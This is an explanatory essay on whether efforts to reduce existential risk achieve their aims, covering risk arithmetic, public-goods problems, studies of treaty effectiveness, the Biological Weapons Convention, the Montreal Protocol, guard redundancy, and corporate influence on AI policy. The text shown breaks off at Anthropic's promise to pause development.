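# Whether interventions to reduce existential risk achieve their intended effects

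## What it means for an intervention to reduce existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts are the usual candidates. An intervention is a deliberate attempt to make such an event less likely. Governments, scientists and charities intervene through treaties, research programmes, safety devices, pauses in the development of a technology, and public warnings. Someone can be confident that a risk is serious without knowing whether a given intervention reduces it.

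### Existential risk and the maxipok rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave existential risk its usual definition. The Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it to cover both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part includes futures that people survive, which the Institute compares to a life sentence or severe brain damage in an individual.

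Existential catastrophes are not limited to extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives cases that would be about as bad without killing everyone: a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, and a climate so damaged that Earth can support far fewer people from then on. She also points out that extinction must happen eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so it is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Defining these catastrophes as permanent makes them hard to identify when they happen. People living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last, and if it collapsed after thirty years, it would not have been an existential catastrophe on one of the definitions Greaves considers. But risk concerns what may happen in the future,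 so an act that makes such a takeover less likely reduces existential risk whichever definition one picks.

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The argument for it rests mostly on the number of future lives at stake. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the chance of losing those lives by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom offered maxipok as an aid to setting priorities, not as an absolute rule, and granted that there are other moral ends.

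Some philosophers who care about the very long term think that the maxipok rule picks the wrong goal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a case in which terrorists have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would also make a degree of authoritarian control permanent, lowering the value of the future by 5% at all times. Humanity can expect 99% of the future's full value without the government and 95% with it, yet maxipok still favors the government. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that most changes with such lasting effects would leave worlds less than a tenth as good as they might have been, which would already count as existential catastrophes. That seems right about the severe cases, but it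 doesn't address the 5% case, so an act can still lower existential risk and be a bad idea.

Whether an act lowers the risk is a narrower question, and maxipok doesn't settle it, because the rule names a goal without specifying which acts serve it. The Institute wrote that knowledge of which actions reduce risk, and which are most cost-effective, "is very limited". (It wrote this in the field's early years, when Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was still a plan, and there has been a good deal of research since.) For example, it thought more money for mapping large asteroids would probably remove a modest fraction of an already small risk. It opposed trying to stop technological progress, partly because the attempt would probably fail, and the resulting disruption, conflict or one-sided renunciation "could easily increase the net level of existential risk". Someone else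 could accept maxipok in full and still campaign for a halt, because they expected it to lower the risk.

### Risk over time, and compared with what

Any figure for a reduction in risk needs a period attached to it. The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, say per year, given that humanity has survived so far. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, draw the hazard rate as a curve that runs through all future time, and define cumulative risk as the total area under the curve. The chance of long-term survival follows from that area:

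chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Cumulative risk in this sense is a sum, so it can exceed 1. A value of 0.1 leaves about a 90% chance of survival, a value of 1 leaves 37%, and a value of 3 leaves 5%. If the hazard rate stays forever above some fixed level greater than zero, however low, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. A steady hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives a cumulative risk of 1 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand, when the chance of having survived is about one in 22,000. Toby Ord calls the solution "existential security", which *What is existential security* describes as a state in which risk keeps trending downwards or is extremely low and roughly stable.

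Thorstad uses "cumulative risk" a little differently, to mean the probability of at least one catastrophe over a long interval, but the two quantities rise and fall together, so his argument still applies. A millionth of a percentage point looks tiny in Bostrom's example. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting the billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. Many of the writers he is answering put the risk in this century alone at 15 to 20%. He adds that people alive now can reduce the risk in nearby centuries but can do rather little about the risk a million centuries from now. How much this weakens the case for reducing risk now depends on the later hazard rate. If that rate is going to fall to almost nothing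 anyway, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving into the distant future by nearly a point, but if it stays high, the gain is close to zero. Thorstad mostly sets aside the possibility of such a fall in this paper.

A "20% cut" in risk may be relative, such as a fall from 10% to 8%, or absolute, such as a fall from 30% to 10%. Cuts given in percentage points below are absolute.

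An intervention reduces existential risk if the risk is lower than it would have been without the intervention, which is the counterfactual. This reduction can differ greatly from the change in risk over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from some weapon is 2% per century when states sign a treaty and 3% ten years later. If the risk would have reached 4% without the treaty, the treaty reduced it by one percentage point, even though the risk rose. The risk might also fall after the signing only because the weapon had become obsolete, in which case the treaty did not reduce it. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this comparison explicit by measuring every action against a baseline in which the actor simply wastes the time or money.

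### From intention to effect

An intervention to reduce existential risk works through a series of stages: proposal, adoption, execution, the response of other actors, a change in the hazard rate, and a change in cumulative risk. The Future of Humanity Institute's second example, a refuge, can illustrate these stages.

Someone proposes a bunker deep underground, with supplies for a decade or more and tools for subsistence farming afterwards. A government or a donor then has to adopt the proposal and pay for it, and the plan has to be carried out. The Institute wanted a quarantined population to live in the refuge continually, but a budget cut could replace them with a crew who go home at weekends and might bring an infection back. Other people respond once the refuge exists. A rival state might see it as preparation for nuclear war, or officials might feel less urgency about preventing one.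 The hazard rate changes only after these steps, by the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise have ended humanity but that the people inside can survive and recover from. The effect on cumulative risk depends on how many years the refuge stays in working order and on what the hazard rate does afterwards.

An intervention that goes through this chain can succeed, meaning it leaves cumulative risk lower than in the counterfactual by roughly the intended amount. It can have no effect, because the chain broke early or the end product does not work. It can have a temporary effect, where the hazard rate drops and then returns to its old path. Or it can backfire, raising either the risk its backers wanted to lower or existential risk as a whole.

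Temporary effects are the ones people most often misjudge, I would say in both directions, if the arithmetic is anything to go by.

If an intervention halves a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for twenty years and then lapses, the area under the curve shrinks by 0.01 (the numbers are again invented). The chance of long-term survival rises by about 1% of its previous value, whatever that was, and this gain remains after the intervention lapses. But if the intervention only postponed a danger, so that the hazard rate is 0.15% a year for the next twenty years, the area returns to its original size and the chance of long-term survival is unchanged.

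Reducing the risk from one source also leaves the others in place. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. In the most favourable version of their model, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad reworked the model to assume a total existential risk of 20% per century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. The programme still protects against pandemics equally well, but the people it saves are more likely to face another catastrophe soon after.

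### A formula for the net reduction

A short formula puts most of the chain in one place:

net reduction = a(wd − bh)

Here a is the chance that the intervention is adopted. If adopted, it has a chance w of working, which reduces risk by d, and a chance b of backfiring, which increases risk by h. Otherwise it has no effect. Both d and h are changes in total existential risk over the same period, such as a century.

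Suppose a treaty's backers say it would cut existential risk by 0.2 percentage points. Let a = 0.4, w = 0.5, d = 0.2 points, b = 0.1 and h = 0.5 points, all invented for this example.

| What happens | Chance | Change in risk | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 60% | none | 0 |
| Adoption, and the treaty works | 20% | −0.2 points | −0.04 points |
| Adoption, and the treaty does nothing | 16% | none | 0 |
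| Adoption, and the treaty backfires | 4% | +0.5 points | +0.02 points |

The net reduction is 0.02 points, a tenth of the headline figure. The treaty is five times as likely to work as to backfire, but a backfire does more harm than a success does good, so the risk of backfire cancels half of the expected gain. The break-even point is b = wd/h. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the net reduction is zero, and above that the treaty increases the risk on average.

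The chance of adoption multiplies the terms in the bracket, so it changes the size of the result but not its sign. Better lobbying therefore increases the expected benefit of a good intervention and the expected harm of a bad one.

The formula assumes that a proposal nobody adopts has no effect, which is doubtful at least for warnings. The Future of Humanity Institute complained that blustering doomsayers use up the public's responsiveness and make sensible efforts look silly by association. The formula also treats the five quantities as independent, but a treaty with a large d probably requires more of its signatories and so has a smaller a.

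Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a much larger model along similar lines in 2023 and ran into the same problem. Its software draws values for each quantity from probability distributions that the user supplies, then randomly determines in each of 150,000 runs whether the project works, does nothing or does harm. The default settings for AI projects include a nontrivial chance of harm. The model assumes that an intervention alters the risk for a few decades at most. Rethink Priorities warns that the model draws the quantities independently of one another, and that a link between, for example, the chance of backfire and the speed of future space settlement could turn a hugely positive result into a hugely negative one. It also doubts that a probability distribution can faithfully represent deep ignorance, since someone has to choose its boundaries more or less arbitrarily.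 The same applies to a, w, d, b and h, so the formula can show which guesses a claim rests on but cannot improve them.

### Why nobody can watch an intervention succeed

Researchers can test most policies by trying them and measuring the results. For example, a city can lower its speed limit and compare road deaths before and after the change. This method does not work for interventions to reduce existential risk, because no existential catastrophe has ever occurred and nobody would be left to measure the results of one that killed everyone.

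Survival is very weak evidence that a safety measure worked. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next decade is 1% without the measure and 0.8% with it, if it works. Someone starts out giving even odds that it works, and the decade passes without a catastrophe. That outcome had a 99.2% chance if the measure works and a 99% chance if it is useless, so they should raise their probability that it works from 50% to about 50.05%. A harmful measure that raised the risk to 1.5% would still be followed by a decade without catastrophe 98.5% of the time.

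Likewise, in many of Rethink Priorities' runs, no catastrophe occurs in the relevant decades with or without the intervention, so the model records no benefit. This usage differs slightly from the one above. An intervention can lower existential risk even in a century that would have gone well anyway, just as a seat belt lowers the risk of death on a journey without a crash. But a journey without a crash doesn't show whether the belt would have held.

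The long human past helps researchers estimate some risks. Researchers cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner used the record of natural catastrophes and the survival rates of other mammals to put the natural hazard rate below one in 870,000 per year. No such record exists for machines and pathogens that nobody has built yet, and the Future of Humanity Institute attributed the great majority of existential risk to human activity of this kind. In those cases, people can check mostly the early steps between an intervention and a reduction in risk, such as whether a legislature passed the law, whether the inspectors turned up, or whether anyone is living in the refuge.

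## Why institutions deliver less protection than was intended

Most proposals to reduce existential risk need a government to adopt and fund them, and many fail at this stage. A government can decline a safeguard that is worth far more to the world than it costs, and may even have good reason to do so, given its own interests.

### Who pays and who benefits

Protection from an existential catastrophe is a public good. Its supplier cannot withhold it from people who did not pay, and one person's protection does not reduce anyone else's. A country that prevents an engineered pandemic protects every other country, including those that contributed nothing.

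Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world (the numbers are invented). If the world consists of 25 countries that benefit equally, each gains 4. A country that paid for the safeguard alone would lose 6, so none of them buys it, even though it is worth ten times its price to the world. If they agreed to split the bill, each would pay 0.4 and gain 4. But each country would do better still if it gained the same 4 while the other 24 paid, which economists call free-riding.

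The problem gets worse when much of the benefit goes to future people. If 90 of the 100 units of benefit go to unborn people, everyone alive today receives 10 in total, and the present citizens of each country receive 0.4. Even a world government would then just break even if it answered only to living people. A treaty between countries can't fix this, because unborn people can't contribute their share or bargain for protection.

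Countries may still provide some safety under this argument. A country that receives 4% of a measure's global benefit should pay for it if that global benefit is worth more than 25 times the cost. The United States, for example, pays for most of the world's search for dangerous asteroids, at well under a billion dollars a year.

National self-interest alone would seem to justify much more protection than countries now provide. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 of them in expectation. American agencies value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they assess regulations, which makes the cut worth at least $340 billion to Americans alive today. Nobody can show that a particular programme would achieve the cut, and this uncertainty is probably part of why no such programme exists. Free-riding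 can explain why a country provides only as much protection as is best for itself, but if it provides much less than that, there must be another cause.

Individual researchers face a smaller version of the same incentives. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) describes work that treats dangerous research as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. A laboratory that works out how to synthesise a deadly pathogen gets the credit, while the whole world bears the risk that someone misuses the method. Some economists would therefore tax or limit such research. But a country that did so might lose its scientists to a country that did not, so these measures also face a free-rider problem.

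Nathan and Hyams also interviewed 16 people in 2019 and 2020 who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a global catastrophe. A UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several thought governments would act only after a disaster of some size. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the interviews show how some insiders see the system but can't measure how well it works. But waiting for a disaster sounds more like a problem inside governments than a result of free-riding, which wouldn't predict it.

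### Voters, elections and political experiments

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, suspect that democracy is part of the problem. They are responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their position in it or their generation. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, which means roughly one person, one vote and equal access to office. Porter and Gibbons reply that the same people would care greatly about survival, and would hesitate to require democracy if another system might protect them better.

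Existential risks are mostly remote, individually improbable and hard to understand without technical knowledge. Porter and Gibbons give three reasons to expect democracies to handle such risks badly:

- Voter ignorance. One vote almost never changes a result, so a voter gains next to nothing by studying the issues, and most voters sensibly don't.
- Voter irrationality. A voter also pays no price for holding an unfounded political belief, and may lose friends by giving it up.
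- Short-termism. Politicians who want re-election favour benefits that voters can see soon, because the later generations who pay for neglect cannot vote them out. Many politicians also depend on money from organisations that want quick results.

Porter and Gibbons propose political experimentalism. Societies would be free to try some non-democratic systems and compare the results, whereas Rawls would rule out all such systems in advance. Candidates include epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed citizens, and lottocracy, which picks legislators by lot and so removes the pressure of elections. Any candidate would have to preserve the other liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience, which excludes today's dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons do not claim that any of these systems would do better. They argue that democracy's visible problems give some reason to doubt that it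 is always the best system, even for someone who knows little about the alternatives.

One objection is that democracies do better than non-democracies on many measures, including wealth and avoiding famine. Porter and Gibbons respond that liberal institutions may deserve the credit, and that outperforming present-day autocracies is little evidence of how democracies compare with liberal systems nobody has tried. They also doubt that reforms within democracy would be enough, because an ombudsman for future generations or extra voting weight for the young might make a country care more about the future without making it any better informed.

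The diagnosis is plausible, though the evidence for it comes mostly from ordinary politics. Surveys that Nathan and Hyams cite suggest that people do not see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes, and do not expect it within 500 years, so a politician who ignores it may be representing voters accurately. The argument also lacks a comparison with non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons criticise how democracies handled COVID-19, but they also think most existing non-democracies would have been badly unprepared for a deadlier virus.

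A harder problem for political experimentalism is that the experiments may never produce a usable result. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system copes best, so observers would have to judge by stand-ins such as preparation for ordinary pandemics. Even then, a handful of countries that also differ in wealth and history would provide a weak comparison. Ending a failed experiment could also be difficult, because citizens who have given up an equal vote have lost the usual means of getting it back. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe. Their requirement that other liberties be preserved offers some protection if somebody can enforce it.

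A better national constitution would not stop countries from free-riding either. If a safeguard costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of only 4, a lottocracy has the same reason to decline it as a democracy.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Treaties are the usual answer to free-riding because they let each country make its own effort conditional on everyone else's, but a treaty can also become a substitute for effort. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) warns that governments without the will for complex or costly changes may adopt a simple fix as "symbolic action". It adds that some proposals for reducing existential risk are too optimistic about what institutions can do.

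*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reviews the evidence on treaties of all kinds. Over ten years, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. Such a study might compare rates of child labour in countries that did and did not join a treaty. The team combined 82 of the studies in a statistical analysis. Those 82 studies cover at most 53 treaties, going by the figures that co-author Mathieu Poirier gave in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Some press accounts say the analysis covered 250,000 treaties, which is roughly how many exist.

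*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effects. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty and was associated with more child labour. One of the largest reductions in child labour came with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking them will have few consequences.

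Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body, were the only design choice that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, had listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so this pattern is less likely to have been picked out after the fact. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also tended to do better, perhaps because a treaty's terms become weaker each time another country has to agree to them.

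The effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may itself change how governments behave. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the changes attributed to the treaty would have happened anyway.

These results are a reason to distrust a treaty with no means of enforcement, but it is hard to say how far they apply to existential risk. The team left out agreements between only two countries, which excluded the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. To compare different outcomes, it converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so a high value can come from plentiful data as well as from a large effect, and trade produces plentiful data. A security treaty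 that prevented one nuclear war in a century might show no effect in any of these studies. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties have either failed or lacked rigorous study.

The finding on enforcement may also partly reflect which countries accept sanctions, since a government will agree to them more readily if it already means to comply. Strict terms could then put other governments off. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, looked for this effect in the gap between signing and ratifying arms-control agreements. The gap is 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. Its size was not statistically significantly related to how many verification mechanisms an agreement contains, or to whether it has procedures for compliance and disputes. This result is mildly encouraging for supporters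 of stricter treaties, but governments usually remove the terms they can't accept before they sign, and a study of signed agreements would miss this.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological or toxin weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

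The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that it passed off as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the convention.

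For two decades the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the world's largest biological weapons programme. This doesn't mean that it backfired, because it was not what led the United States to disarm. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the convention's meetings, calls it an "underlying success" that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared. The convention probably helped by making the weapons disreputable, but they are also unreliable and difficult to control, so some states might have avoided them anyway.

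The Soviet case is awkward for the view that elections are what stop governments from taking the long view. Soviet leaders faced no competitive elections and could plan decades ahead, and they used that freedom to build weapons that endangered everyone. (Porter and Gibbons would exclude such a regime from their experiments, of course.)

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have tried to add verification to the treaty. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose commercial and military secrets. Verification is technically difficult because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In 2022 the members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session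 of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). Delegates were still negotiating the group's report in August 2026, with a deadline in December (CBW Events, *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Even if they agree on a report, a later conference of the members would still have to decide what to do.

The Biological Weapons Convention's permanent office, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, has about four regular staff. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The equivalent body for chemical weapons, which carries out inspections unlike the unit, employs around 500 people. Some of the unit's work depends on donations. *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes how the unit sought outside money to help African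 members apply the convention at home.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful treaty. Its members committed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, and have now eliminated about 98% of these chemicals. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect from environmental treaties as a group in their synthesis, so an average like theirs can hide a large success.

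The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually strong. The American government estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from fewer skin cancers, would far exceed its costs even if no other country acted. In the example of the safeguard that costs 10, the United States would be a country whose own share of the benefit is 50. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes.

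The protocol also changed the incentives of reluctant countries. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' costs of switching away from them.

Cheating on CFCs is also much easier to detect than cheating on biological weapons, because CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. No comparable measurement would have exposed Biopreparat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

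It's hard to know which of these features mattered most, since they all came together in one treaty. For biological weapons, detection looks like the main thing missing. Trade restrictions put pressure on countries that refuse to join, but the Soviet Union had joined. Sanctions for cheating would probably have changed little without inspections, because they would have required proof that the other members had no way to get.

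### When more guards make a facility less secure

Engineers often add backups for unreliable parts, which they call redundancy. If one guard misses 10% of intruders, two such guards working independently will both miss only 1%. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

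One is the common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every backup at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains it with aircraft engines. Each additional engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being such an insider, and that one is enough to defeat all the others. With the 10% error rate from before, security fails 10.9% of the time with one guard, 3.0% with two, 3.1% with three and 4.0% with four, so the best number is two. These figures are invented, but insider guards are a real danger. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites one database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside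 the nuclear industry.

Sagan's next reason is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the job. The design researcher Don Norman suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, but apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down. The remaining reason is overconfidence, where people who trust a backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

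In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that all this can happen but shows how much depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. He also tried a model in which guards start at 10% and become more effective together. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the chances of stopping it are as follows.

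| Assumption about each added guard | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% |

Sagan's version seems the least realistic, because facilities around the world employ far more than six guards, and the extra guards presumably improve security. Bunn also gives reasons why more guards might help. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that no insider is ever alone with it. But interviews with guards suggested that rushed expansion after 2001 had left staff overtired and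 weakened background checks.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system with Sagan's three mechanisms built in: insider threats, shirking and overconfidence. Insiders made the system backfire, because managers responded to each fall in security by hiring more guards, whom they could not supervise properly. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from insiders, but overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that these effects are possible, but it does not use data on how strong the mechanisms are at real facilities, and its result depends on assuming that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a Stanford panel, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders. Bunn had proposed measuring how the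 size of a guard force affects its performance, using the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage.

Redundancy is most useful when the backups are unlikely to fail for the same reason and someone remains responsible for each of them. Three hydraulic lines protect an airliner little more than one if they all run through the same part of the fuselage, as Norman says they did in a DC-10 that lost all three together. Similarly, a second underground refuge with its own crew and supplies would be a useful backup if an infection got into the first, but not if both crews had caught the disease before the doors closed.

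## How self-interested actors redirect safety efforts

After a government adopts a safeguard, people and companies still have to write the rules, staff the office and fund the work. They may have goals besides safety, and they can substantially change the intervention while keeping its name.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the companies it should restrain. In the classic account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want because they have far more at stake in it than any member of the public. Suppose a rule shuts new competitors out of a market and costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year. If ten companies split the proceeds equally, each gains $50 million a year and can afford many lobbyists to defend the rule. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting it to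 save $5. Resisting capture is therefore a public good too, and people free-ride on it much as countries free-ride on protection from pandemics.

Stigler was mostly thinking of rules that are too strict, such as licences that keep newcomers out. These rules hurt consumers, but they may not hurt safety. A licence that left only three AI developers in business would raise prices, but it might also mean fewer companies racing each other. Later writers also count rules that are too weak as capture, and for existential risk, a rule too weak to reduce the risk is the more worrying outcome.

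Sincere campaigners can make capture easier. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for one day a week. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' arguments. The bootleggers also cared about the details, because they wanted limits on legal sales without a crackdown on illegal ones. Campaigners in this position may win the law they asked for but find that other interests have shaped what it does.

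But such coalitions sometimes produce good rules. The largest makers of CFCs expected to profit from selling the substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol still phased the chemicals out. So a company's gain from a safety rule is poor evidence that the rule is bad.

### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say capture has occurred only if a policy harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European and British think tanks. They approached nobody then working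 for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of channels through which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example the interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would hand China victory in an "AI arms race" |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
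| Academic capture | 10 | Companies supply the money and computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and want to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm promises money to candidates who oppose regulation |

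Companies exert much of their influence before anyone has drafted a law. One European interviewee thought this early stage might matter most, because it determines what the draft will look like. Companies can also offer their own safety policies as a model, or shift the debate to technical questions. A former congressional staffer compared this shift to arguing about military statistics with the military, which knows more and can always produce another number.

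This channel is hard to close because governments need technical expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to people who know the technology, and that in AI these people mostly work for the dominant companies. Some companies also pay for technical staff in government offices. The former staffer thought extra technical expertise made Congress less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could mean the companies were buying leniency, or that the staff were talking lawmakers out of bad ideas.

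Industry has more people working on policy than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which companies hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Some industry lobbyists used to work in government. Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

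Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said developers had no reason yet to build regulatory barriers because they had not found a way to make money, though that has since changed. Another said such barriers mattered little when training a model cost a billion dollars.

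These interviews are good evidence of what well-placed observers believed in early 2024, but they can't show how often influence changed a policy. Giving interviewees a list of channels also probably encouraged them to find examples. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead used news articles about large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper found 27 known patterns of corporate capture, of the kind that tobacco, drug and oil companies have used. News coverage is better evidence of attempts to influence a policy than of what the policy would otherwise have been.

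*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against focusing on capture by AI companies, because technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors. The regulator could then obstruct useful products to protect these professions without making anything safer.

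Companies can also try to defeat a rule they dislike by calling it "regulatory capture", a tactic described in the forum post *Reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that make this accusation. People who distrust every rule that a large company supports will be easy to recruit against a good one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that writes its own safety rules can shape them without having to influence a regulator. Anthropic, an AI developer whose founders left OpenAI partly out of concern for safety, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also promised to pause development and deployment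 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

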